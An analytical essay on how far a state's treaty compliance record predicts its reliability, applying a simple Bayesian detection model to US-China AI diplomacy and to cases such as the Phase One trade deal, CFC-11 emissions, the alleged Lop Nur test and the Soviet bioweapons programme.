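# Pitfalls in Judging a State's Reliability from Its Treaty Compliance Record

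## What a compliance record is and how it can change a belief

A state's compliance record is the known history of the commitments it has kept and broken. Governments and analysts consult such records when deciding whether to sign a new agreement with a state they do not trust, and in 2026 they are doing so over artificial intelligence (AI). In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). People who expect China to keep a stricter agreement than these cite its past conduct, and so do people who expect China to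 break one.

On the sceptical side, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China has a "consistent history" of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. They go on to predict that Beijing would enter an AI arms control agreement because it "intends to cheat". The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative Washington think tank, urged the Trump administration to treat the May summit in Beijing as a "compliance checkpoint" on what the two leaders had agreed in Busan, South Korea, the previous October.

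Others read the history more favorably. Dan Plesch and Manuel Galileo, writing in Asia Times during that same summit, point out that China has pledged for six decades never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and that the pledge has held as declared policy. Their article is about nuclear arms and mentions AI only in passing. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a University of Maryland paper, rejects the view that China wants the benefits of its position without the responsibility. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also defends the country's record, stating that China "has strictly observed its obligations" under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ and toxin weapons. A November 2025 white paper from the ministry covers both China's arms control practice and its position on AI.

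The reasoning in all of these arguments is the same as a bank's when it reads a borrower's credit history. It is reasonable, but it can fail in several places, most of which are easier to see once the terms are clear.

### Compliance, effectiveness and reliability

Compliance is conduct that matches what an agreement requires, whatever the reason for it. Effectiveness is how much difference the agreement made. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala draws this distinction in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000), where he calls a rule effective if it leads to observable, desired changes in behaviour. This standard is modest, since a rule can meet it without solving the underlying problem. A state's reliability is how likely it is to keep a commitment when it would gain by breaking it.

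Any one of these can be present without the other two. Suppose a treaty caps each member's fishing fleet at 100 boats. A country that owns 60 boats and wants no more complies, but the treaty has changed nothing there, and if the government would have cheated had it wanted 150, nobody will find out. Another country wants 200 boats but stops at 120 because of the treaty. It gave in to temptation and is in breach, yet the treaty has kept its fleet 80 boats smaller. A third country's government would honour the cap even if doing so seriously hurt its interests, but its registry misclassifies one vessel and its fleet stands at 101, the same size it would have been without the treaty. That government is reliable, although it is in breach and the treaty had no effect on it.

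States often comply with treaties that barely change their behavior. Raustiala writes that for most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect but had almost no effect on whaling. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states fully met many of their environmental commitments because their economies had collapsed and they were polluting less. Raustiala expected them to breach those commitments once their economies recovered. Rules can also change behavior even when people break them. American drivers routinely exceed speed limits but still drive more slowly than they would without them. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first few months, though most of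 that group were from out of state.

Raustiala concludes that "evidence of compliance without more is largely meaningless". He was writing about whether treaties work, but his warning also applies to judging whether a particular government deserves trust. An observer who took the former Soviet states' clean environmental records as a sign of good faith would have learned nothing about what those governments would do once their closed factories reopened.

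There was no temptation to break the agreement in those years. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010), a survey of the political science, describes the dominant view of agreements that no outside authority can enforce, which is that they last as long as each party gains more from continuing than from abandoning them. While that condition holds, a cynical government complies just as an honourable one does. Simmons also notes that most theories of credible commitment assume a promise can be rational to make today and rational to break tomorrow. Reliability is about whether a state keeps its promise once breaking it has become rational, but much of a compliance record covers times when the state had little reason to break its word.

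Exit, or lawful withdrawal from an agreement, differs from breaking the agreement while still a party. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from May 2026, compares two cases. Japan withdrew from the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934 and began building warships without limit, after its partners had spent years planning their navies around the treaty's restrictions. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Both left their partners worse off, but only the Soviet programme was a violation. A state that always gave proper notice and withdrew before doing what an agreement prohibited would keep a perfect compliance record but still be a poor partner for anyone who needed the agreement to last.

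### From conduct to forecast

To get from what a state did under old treaties to what it will do under a new one, a reader has to pass through five stages:

conduct → detection → public record → judgement of character → forecast

Errors can enter at every arrow, beginning with detection. A violation can't count against a state until somebody notices it, and the R Street Institute stresses that the parties that honoured the convention did not see the Soviet defection coming. A reader in 1975 would have listed the convention among the commitments the Soviet Union had kept. The whaling quotas, a standard example of near-perfect compliance, have a similar problem. In a footnote, Raustiala reports later evidence that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its catch data to appear compliant, and that it may have exceeded its quotas substantially.

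A government may keep quiet about a breach it has detected, or allege one it has not detected, so the public record omits some breaches and includes some unfounded accusations. Some of the record also comes from the state being judged. For example, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China has sent the United Nations an annual declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention since 1988. On its own, such a declaration shows only that China filed it, but it is better than silence because outsiders can compare it with other information.

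Inferring a state's character from its compliance record requires a view about why it behaved as it did. By Dodge and Hochberg's account, China used its national power to stop its trade partners from enforcing their agreements. If so, the episode is stronger evidence of what China does when its partners cannot or will not enforce an agreement than of what it would do if they could. The trade record alone therefore does not establish Dodge and Hochberg's broader conclusion that Beijing intends to cheat, though they may be right.

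The forecaster then applies this judgement of the state's character to an agreement with a new subject and new stakes. Simmons cites work suggesting that a reputation may not carry over between unrelated fields, and that governments often cultivate several reputations at once.

A compliance record consists of conduct, so it excludes statements, even when people offer them as evidence of trustworthiness. For example, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists in favour of international coordination. These statements are useful because they bear on what China wants, and a state that fears an outcome has less reason to cheat on an agreement to prevent it.

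### The arithmetic of a clean record

The step from record to character has an exact form, Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express what a reader believes before looking at the record. Someone who thinks a state is as likely to be reliable as unreliable starts at 1 to 1; someone who gives it a 20% chance of being reliable starts at 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the state is reliable than if it is not. A ratio of 10 to 1 is strong evidence for reliability. A ratio of 1 to 1 means the evidence is equally probable either way, so it should not change the reader's belief. The posterior odds express what the reader believes after taking the record into account.

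Much of the disagreement over China is about the prior odds, not its record. When Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts would make American firms obey a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese firms did not, they are reasoning from institutions. Their argument would be just as strong or weak if China had never signed anything. Simmons describes another source of prior belief, the costly signal. If joining an agreement is difficult from the start, for instance because a hostile legislature has to ratify it, a government that does not intend to comply will usually not join, so joining is some evidence of its intentions before there is any conduct to examine. General distrust also affects the prior odds, and there is plenty of it. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes two governments growing steadily more sceptical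 of each other's AI strategy. Two readers who give a record exactly the same weight can still reach very different conclusions if their prior odds were far apart.

How much does a clean record weigh? A small model gives an answer. Suppose there are two types of state, reliable and unreliable. Let v be the chance that a state of a given type violates any one agreement, and let d be the detection probability, the chance that a violation, if it happens, comes to public notice. The chance that an agreement produces a known violation is then v times d, or vd. The chance that it produces none is 1 − vd, and the chance of a clean record over n agreements is

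(1 − vd)^n

All values of v and d below illustrate how the formula behaves. They are not estimates for China or any other state.

Suppose a reliable state violates one agreement in twenty (v = 0.05), an unreliable state violates two in five (v = 0.40), and nine in ten violations are detected (d = 0.9). For the reliable state, vd is 0.045, so its chance of a clean record over ten agreements is 0.955 to the tenth power, or about 63%. For the unreliable state, vd is 0.36, so its chance is 0.64 to the tenth power, or about 1.2%. The ratio of these chances is about 55 to 1, so a clean record strongly favours reliability. The table shows this result with two others.

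| Ten agreements, no known violation | v if reliable | v if unreliable | d | Chance of clean record if reliable | Chance of clean record if unreliable | Weight in favour of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting to break, well watched | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 63% | 1.2% | 55 to 1 |
| Tempting to break, poorly watched | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 95% | 66% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Easy to keep, well watched | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 91% | 83% | 1.1 to 1 |

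The three records should change a belief by very different amounts, even though they look identical to an outsider, with ten agreements and no known breach in each. A sceptic who starts at odds of 1 to 4, a 20% chance that the state is reliable, should move to about 93% after the well-watched record of tempting agreements, but only to about 26% after the poorly watched record and about 21% after the easy one.

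When detection is poor, the clean record is weak evidence of reliability because an unreliable state would probably have one too. Such a state would have broken about four of the ten agreements, with a two-in-three chance that none of the violations was detected. Additional clean agreements strengthen the evidence slowly. When d is 0.1, it takes about 112 of them to provide as much evidence as ten do when d is 0.9.

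Compliance with easy agreements is weak evidence for another reason, which is that reliable and unreliable states behave almost alike under them. Even if monitoring caught every violation, ten clean agreements with v at 0.01 for reliable states and 0.02 for unreliable ones would favour reliability by only 1.1 to 1. Easy agreements, such as the whaling quotas, have little of what political scientists call depth, meaning how far an agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done without it.

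Plesch and Galileo cite China's no-first-use pledge in Asia Times. A government that dropped this declared policy would presumably have to announce the fact for the change to have any diplomatic effect, so d is close to 1. The weight of the six-decade record therefore depends almost wholly on the two values of v, and so on how often a less reliable government in China's position would have wanted to abandon the pledge. If it would have wanted to often, the record is impressive. If a weaker nuclear power had little to gain from threatening first use, the record is closer to the bottom row of the table. For China's actual war plans, d is far lower. Plesch and Galileo acknowledge the objection that doctrine and operational practice may diverge and reply that it "risks shifting the goalposts". In the formula, however, the declaration and the war plans are separate commitments with very different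 chances of detection, so a clean record on the declaration cannot stand in for one on the plans.

### Proven violations and mere charges

Poor detection makes proven violations rarer, but it does not weaken them as evidence, as it does a clean record. The chance of catching an unreliable state in breach of a given agreement is its v times d, and the chance of catching a reliable one is its own, smaller v times the same d. Dividing the first by the second cancels d. With the figures above, the result is 0.40 divided by 0.05, so a proven violation counts 8 to 1 against reliability whether observers catch nine violations in ten or one in a hundred.

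Most large states have mixed records, and whether such a record favours reliability can depend on d. Suppose that ten agreements yield one proven violation and nine with no known breach. If d is 0.9, the nine clean agreements favour reliability by about 37 to 1 and the violation counts against it by 8 to 1, so the whole record favours reliability by about 4.6 to 1. If d is 0.1, the nine clean agreements favour reliability by only 1.4 to 1, and the whole record counts against it by about 5.8 to 1. A critic who cites the one breach and a defender who cites the nine clean agreements may therefore agree on the facts but disagree about how many breaches went unseen, which they seldom argue about directly.

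So far the model has allowed no mistakes in the other direction. In practice some charges are false alarms, charges of violation against a state that was complying. An intelligence service can misread a photograph, and a rival may have reasons to accuse. Let f be the chance that a complying state faces such a charge over a given agreement. The chance of a charge, true or false, becomes

vd + (1 − v)f

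If d = 0.1 and f = 0.05, again only as an illustration, true charges contribute 0.04 and false ones 0.03 for the unreliable state, for a total of 0.07. For the reliable state, true charges contribute 0.005 and false ones 0.0475, for a total of 0.0525. The ratio is about 1.3 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 for a proven violation, so an unsettled charge is very weak evidence that a state is unreliable.

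A charge carries little weight at these values because false alarms outnumber real detections. About nine in ten charges against the reliable state are false. Even for a reader who starts at even odds between the two types, only some 37% of charges would be true. Better detection helps considerably: with d at 0.9 and the same rate of false alarms, a charge counts about 4.2 to 1. Poor detection greatly weakens an unproven charge but doesn't affect the weight of a proven violation, which is a strong reason for a reader to find out how well established each entry on a list of violations is before counting them. Three proven violations of separate agreements would count 512 to 1 against a state, while three charges of the weak kind would count about 2.4 to 1.

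False alarms also make a clean record slightly weaker evidence of reliability, because the record then partly reflects luck in not being falsely accused. With d at 0.1 and f at 0.05, ten agreements without a charge favour reliability by 1.2 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 if there were no false alarms.

### What the model assumes

The model is crude, and the 55 to 1 ratio depends especially on its simplifications. One is that there are only two types of state, with very different chances of cheating. Simmons describes a family of theories that similarly sort governments into committed and uncommitted types. This is convenient, but real governments are spread along a scale. A third state with v at 0.10 would be twice as likely to cheat as the reliable one, yet ten clean, well-watched agreements would favour the reliable state over it by only about 1.6 to 1. A clean record is therefore good evidence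 that a state isn't a habitual cheat, but much weaker evidence that it is very reliable rather than fairly reliable.

The formula also treats the ten agreements as independent tests, which is right only if a state decides separately each time whether to comply. If the leadership decides once whether to cheat on all ten, the agreements are more like a single test, and the 55 to 1 ratio drops to about 1.6 to 1. Most states presumably fall between these extremes. Ten arms control treaties under the same ministry and the same leader provide fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence, though it is hard to say how many fewer.

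Another assumption is that v stays constant, meaning that a state of a given type is as likely to break the next agreement as it was to break the earlier ones. Simmons separates what a government must give up to join an agreement from the penalties it faces for breaking one, and high enough penalties change what the government wants to do. So v depends on the agreement as well as on the character of the state. A government may keep ten promises that are easy to keep and break an eleventh that is hard to keep, without any change in its character. Dodge and Hochberg come close to saying this of China when they write that it will take part in an AI framework only so far as its leaders expect a comparative advantage. If they are right, that is awkward for their argument, because the record of a state that decides each case on its payoffs mostly reflects old payoffs. China's bad record on trade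 would then be about as poor a guide to an AI agreement as its good record on anything else. The same reasoning gives some support to the Heritage Foundation's wish to check the Busan commitments first. They were only months old, and the same two leaders had made them, so the incentives had had less time to change.

The model also treats v and d as unrelated, though they are almost certainly related. A government that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat, so a low violation rate under close inspection may be due more to the inspections than to the state's reliability. This matters a lot for AI if the R Street Institute is correct that a research programme that honours an AI treaty would look the same from outside as one that breaks it. A record built under inspection would then overstate how well the state is likely to comply with an agreement that nobody could inspect.

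Finally, d, the chance that a violation is detected, cancelled out of the calculation for a proven violation only because it was the same for both types of state, which may not be true. A reliable state's violations are more likely to be accidents, and it has less reason to conceal them than an unreliable state, which plans its violations and hides them. If observers catch 90% of the reliable state's breaches and only 30% of the unreliable state's, a proven violation counts 2.7 to 1 against reliability instead of 8 to 1. If they catch only 10% of the unreliable state's breaches, a proven violation counts very slightly in favour of reliability, because the unreliable state commits more breaches but hides them so well that fewer are proven.

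## Which violations come to light

The detection probability d, which was a single number in the calculation for a clean record, depends on a series of events, any of which may fail to happen. A violation has to leave a trace, such as a missing shipment, a gas in the air or a tremor in the ground, and somebody has to be in a position to see it. Analysts have to attribute the trace to a particular state and to conduct that the agreement forbids. Whoever knows about the violation has to decide to disclose it, and other governments then have to accept the finding. If they do not, the violation still enters the record, but only as a disputed charge.

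A violation's chance of passing all five stages is the product of its chances of passing each one, given that it has passed the earlier ones. If each chance is 80%, about 33% of violations end up as accepted findings. If one chance drops to 10%, the figure falls to about 4%, and raising the other four to 100% would increase it only to 10%.

Conspicuous breaches are more likely to be detected, attributed, disclosed and believed. A missile silo leaves a bigger trace than a laboratory experiment. Monitoring instruments and informants are most concentrated where rich countries have paid for them. A breach is easy to attribute when only a state could have committed it and it took place on that state's own territory. Disclosing a breach carries little risk if the evidence is already public, but a lot if it came from a spy. Governments most readily believe what they can check for themselves.

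So a state's record can both understate its breaches and overrepresent the conspicuous ones. Suppose a state commits two conspicuous breaches, each with a 90% chance of coming out, and 20 hidden ones, each with a 5% chance. On average the public learns of 2.8 breaches out of 22, so the record looks far better than the conduct. Of those 2.8, 1.8 are conspicuous, although conspicuous breaches make up only about a tenth of the total. Critics and defenders will focus on those two and may judge the state by them, even though its other 20 breaches were of a different kind. China's record has examples of both kinds.

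### Purchases anyone could count

In January 2020 the United States and China signed the Phase One trade deal, a truce in their tariff war. China agreed to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over the next two years than it would have at 2017 levels. The target was $502.4 billion, as The Jakarta Post (2022) reported, and actual purchases came to $288.8 billion. The trade economist Chad Bown (2022), in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, put this at 57% of the commitment. China bought less than it would have if purchases had stayed at the 2017 level. Purchases of farm goods reached 83% of their target, according to Mullen in *US-China trade deal a 'historic failure'*.

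This shortfall passed almost every stage automatically, so d for this commitment was as close to 1 as it ever gets. Each sale left an entry in the trade statistics. According to ABC 17 News' *China misses trade targets it promised to Trump*, Bown used US Commerce Department data, so publishing the result put no secret source at risk. The deal specified the buyer and the amount, and a government that doubted the result could repeat the calculation.

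China's shortfall is easy to see, but that doesn't explain why it happened. Bown blames the deal's design as well as its execution, and concludes that governments shouldn't sign deals they cannot fulfil when something unforeseen happens, in this case a pandemic and a recession. If a reliable government would probably have missed the target too, the miss is weak evidence about reliability, however well documented it is.

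The purchase figures also draw attention away from the rest of the dispute. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, writes that American negotiators seem to have struggled to secure commitments in some areas. Some experts judged that China had pushed most issues involving subsidies, technology transfer and intellectual property theft into future talks. Nothing China did on those postponed issues could count as a breach, because it had not yet made any commitments on them. Even when a breach is obvious, a government may take years to act on it. In October 2025, nearly four years after the purchase period ended, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2025) opened an investigation into whether China had fully implemented the deal.

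### A banned gas and two monitoring stations

CFC-11, a chemical once common in refrigeration and insulating foam, destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, all production for such uses should have ended by 2010. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that global emissions had begun rising again around 2013. Somebody was breaking the rules, but it was impossible to tell who from a global average.

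Locating the source of the CFC-11 emissions required monitoring stations near it. "The further you get from the source, the more diffuse the signal becomes," the atmospheric scientist Matthew Rigby told Eos. Two stations were close enough, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* describes spikes of CFC-11 as polluted air passed over them, and the spikes grew after 2012. Rigby's team used weather models to trace the air's origin. As the researchers recount in Dialogue Earth, they traced the emissions mainly to Shandong, Hebei and surrounding provinces. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, which accounted for roughly 40 to 60% of the estimated global increase.

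That left the source of another 40 to 60% unidentified. The network had stations in eastern Asia, Europe, North America and Australia, and those outside Asia detected declining regional emissions. It had no comparable stations near most of Africa, South America, India or Central Asia, and the two Asian stations largely could not detect emissions from western China. A factory in one of those places could have added to the global total without its emissions being attributed to any country. An article on the finding in The Conversation (2019) acknowledged the network's shortcomings in detecting regional emissions and called for more stations. China's breach was detected partly because the country is upwind of two well-equipped neighbours.

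The measurements also estimate tonnes of gas only at the provincial level, and can't show who made it or which officials knew. Chinese authorities had already identified and closed some illegal production facilities, and emissions fell substantially by 2019, after the 2018 findings. This looks more like a state that at first failed to police its firms, and later did, than like a decision in Beijing to cheat. Both are failures of compliance, but they support different forecasts of future behavior. The fall in emissions is also much less well known than the violation.

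### A tremor near Lop Nur

China declared a moratorium on nuclear testing in 1996. *Holding the line* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, marks the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary by crediting it with "restraint, reliability, and responsibility". China also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that year. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but China has not ratified it and it has never entered into force.

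On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly broken the ban on nuclear testing. In the text of his speech (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*), he said one test took place on June 22, 2020, and alleged that China concealed its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. He also mentioned preparations for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. CNN's Hansler and Atwood, in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, took this as the yield of the 2020 test, but DiNanno gave no yield for that test.

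The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the treaty's monitoring network, replied the same day that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on that date. Eleven days later the CTBTO (2026) added that its network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were "far below that level", and the data alone could not establish their cause. The two statements are compatible because the events were too weak to classify.

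American officials were more certain. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw described a "probable explosion" of magnitude 2.75 that did not resemble mining or an earthquake (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Nuclear Testing*). The Makanchi station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from the Lop Nur test site, recorded the signal (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Makanchi belongs to the CTBTO's own network, so the two sides agree that there was a signal but disagree about what it means.

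Independent analysts have not settled it:

- The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found strong compressional waves relative to shear waves, which explosions can produce. Earthquakes can produce them too, especially when only one good station hears the event. NORSAR "cannot confirm or refute" the charge, as Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports.
- The CTBTO's coordinates lie more than 100 kilometres from the test site, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese research institute. This counts somewhat against the charge, though NORSAR warns that nobody can fix the location tightly.
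- CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from a Washington think tank, reports no seismic event at the site in several geological databases. Those databases may simply not reach down to magnitude 2.75.

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) shows how common seismic events of this size are. The CTBTO's routine bulletin for the region is complete only down to about magnitude 4, and it listed one event over the three days around the alleged test. Kitov reprocessed the same network's data, searching for waveforms similar to those of known events, and found 30 candidates. Their timing suggested that most came from open-pit mining and other industry. A small nuclear test could go unnoticed among such events, and an industrial blast could be mistaken for a test.

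China's government rejects the charge. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called it "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless" and said that China honours the moratorium (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*). Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, argued that the CTBTO's failure to detect a test "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless (*China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026).

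The network's failure to identify a test does not show that China didn't conduct one. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that decoupling in rock can cut the apparent yield of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton test would then look like one of 8 to 15 tons, far below the 500-ton threshold, and the network would probably miss it. One point in China's favour is that seismologists can compare new signals with recordings of earlier explosions at Lop Nur, which two experts quoted by Liang think may allow detection down to a few tons. The threshold at a known test site may thus be much lower than the general figure, though the 2020 signal was still too weak for a confident verdict.

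The treaty provides for on-site inspections that might resolve such a dispute, but only once it enters into force. That still requires nine ratifications, including those of the United States and China.

Washington's timing also affected the record. In a 2019 compliance report, the United States had already said that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but did not conclude that China had violated the treaty. The April 2025 report did not mention the alleged 2020 test, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026). Washington made the accusation in a speech the day after the last US-Russian nuclear arms treaty expired, and used it to explain Donald Trump's order to resume American testing. Chinese officials call the accusation a pretext. Washington's motive explains the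 timing of the charge, but the charge may still be true.

Few others have accepted the finding. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, noted in February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed it. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expected the Non-Aligned states to refuse to criticise China on the basis of American claims. For now, the episode belongs in the record as an unsettled charge and carries little weight. Thirty years without a known test under the moratorium is good evidence that China has set off no large nuclear explosions, but much weaker evidence that it has set off none of a few tons.

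### A programme without inspectors

The Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed an estimated tens of thousands of people, was a far larger breach than anything alleged at Lop Nur, and most of it stayed hidden for nearly two decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the fermenters used to grow germs for weapons resemble those used for vaccines. Biopreparat, the organisation at the programme's centre, operated from the mid-1970s under cover of civilian pharmaceutical work.

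In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the accident failed to expose the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States raised the matter publicly in 1980. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible for years. Boris Yeltsin conceded in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. In 1994, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues provided scientific proof by mapping the victims and showing that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

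Doubt at the time was reasonable. In 1981 the United States also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a toxin weapon, "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia. Meselson and others later identified the yellow spots as bee droppings, though the US government never withdrew the charge. An observer in 1982 therefore had two American accusations against the same state, one sound and the other very probably a false alarm, and could not easily tell which was which.

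Many arms control treaties lack inspectors. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 by their oversight, using a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Treaties in the top group let an independent body check what states report. Those in the second rely on self-reporting, those in the third only let parties raise concerns, and those in the fourth have no oversight. The fourth group is the largest, at nearly 40%. That figure is a share of agreements, although it is labelled in the paper's heading as 40% of "all regulated weapons", and one agreement may cover many weapons or few.

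The same analysis, the product of a two-day research event, counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Governments can also use satellites and spies to monitor treaties that lack formal oversight, but the findings are initially secret, and a government then has to decide whether to reveal them.

### Why governments keep violations secret

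In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev's government in private, and the public heard most of the story only after the Soviet Union had dissolved. For about two years, the public record of Soviet compliance therefore left out much of what the two governments knew.

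The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson offer two explanations for this kind of silence. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) explains that a government that reveals a violation may also reveal how it learned of it, and lose access to the agent or communications it was monitoring. If this fear keeps governments silent, they should share more intelligence when the recipient can protect it. Carnegie and Carson tested this on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, and found that states gave it more intelligence after it became better at protecting secrets. The number of suspected nuclear facilities also fell.

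*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) adds a less obvious motive for hiding another state's violation. Carnegie and Carson use a formal model and the history of American nonproliferation policy to argue that a government will sometimes hide a breach because it wants the rules to survive. When a violation is exposed, the other parties learn that cheating is going on, and those that complied because they thought everyone else did may reconsider. A neighbour may start its own weapons programme, for example. The evidence comes from the nuclear field, where one state's programme frightens its neighbours unusually badly, so the argument may apply less well to trade agreements. It is also limited to secrets that were eventually released.

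The nuclear dispute with China moved from public accusation to private talks within a year. After the accusation in February, the Trump administration held quiet talks with Beijing about its arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). By October the two sides were discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). If those talks go well, Washington will have a reason to say less about whatever it finds next. A period with no reported violations could then reflect either better conduct by China or better diplomacy between the two countries.

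### When closer monitoring makes conduct look worse

Secrecy makes a state's record look too clean, but improved monitoring can make it look too bad. The most thorough argument about this effect of monitoring concerns human rights. Researchers commonly use the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department to score governments on torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. These scores hardly improved worldwide over several decades, even as dictatorships fell and human rights treaties spread.

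In *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* (2013), Ann Marie Clark and Kathryn Sikkink argued that the reports behind human rights scores had grown longer and more detailed, that activists were supplying better information, and that monitors had widened their idea of what counts as an abuse. A government that behaved as it had 20 years before could therefore get a worse score. David Richards, who helped create one of the data sets they criticised, called this effect a myth in a 2016 reply.

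Christopher Fariss tried to correct for the problem in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014). The model assumes that each country has a true level of respect for rights in each year, θ, which nobody observes directly. Each published score depends on θ and on how strict the scorers are:

chance of a score of k or lower = F(α − βθ)

Here F is a curve that turns any number into a probability, β measures how closely the score tracks real conduct, and α is the standard, so the same conduct earns lower scores when α rises. Fariss let α change from year to year for scores based on the annual reports, but held it fixed for records of events such as genocides and mass killings, which researchers revise as new evidence appears. If the annual scores stay flat while the event records improve, the model estimates that the standard tightened and conduct got better. By these estimates,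 respect for human rights has risen since about the 1980s. The correction also made states that had ratified the UN Convention Against Torture look better than others, when they had previously looked worse.

In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov argued that the upward trend in Fariss's model came entirely from its anchor, the records of mass killing, which are rare and extreme events. When they replaced the data on torture, political imprisonment and other lesser abuses with random numbers, the model produced an identical trend. When they relaxed Fariss's assumptions so that every indicator could carry similar weight, the improvement vanished. Fariss replied in 2019 that they had misunderstood how the standard changes. He argued that it shifts when monitors write their reports, before academics turn the reports into scores, and he cited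 simulations that supported the original conclusion.

The random-number test seriously undermines the estimated size of the correction. It does not settle whether monitors became stricter, though that is hard to doubt given how the reports have changed. The test shows that researchers cannot work out from the scores alone how much stricter monitors became. They need outside evidence, and their answer depends heavily on which evidence they trust.

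Lists of treaty violations have the same weakness, and usually no one tries to correct for it. On September 30, 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026). If the work succeeds, the United States could detect suspicious signals from Lop Nur more often even if China's activity there does not change. The number of charges per decade would then rise, and a reader who took that number at face value would conclude that China's compliance was getting worse.

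### Estimating what nobody saw

The economist Jonathan Feinstein proposed a method for this problem in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990), and applied the approach to tax audits and to safety inspections at nuclear power plants. It gives committing a violation and detecting one separate equations. Let F(x) be the chance that a plant violates a rule, where x stands for anything that affects the temptation, such as the cost of complying. Let G(z) be the chance that an inspector catches an existing violation, where z stands for anything that affects the search, such as the inspector's experience. Then

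chance of a reported violation = F(x) × G(z)

This is the earlier model, except that each factor can now vary with circumstances. The method searches for the F and G that make the observed pattern of reports most probable.

The share of plants with reported violations is the violation rate multiplied by the detection rate, and the data contain only this product. If inspectors report violations at 20% of plants, perhaps 20% are in violation and inspectors catch them all, or perhaps 40% are and inspectors catch half. To separate the two rates, an analyst needs something that changes detection without changing the temptation to violate, or the reverse. Suppose chance decides which of two inspectors visits each plant, and Ana reports violations at 20% of her plants and Ben at 10% of his. Their plants are alike on average, so Ben must be catching violations half as often as Ana.

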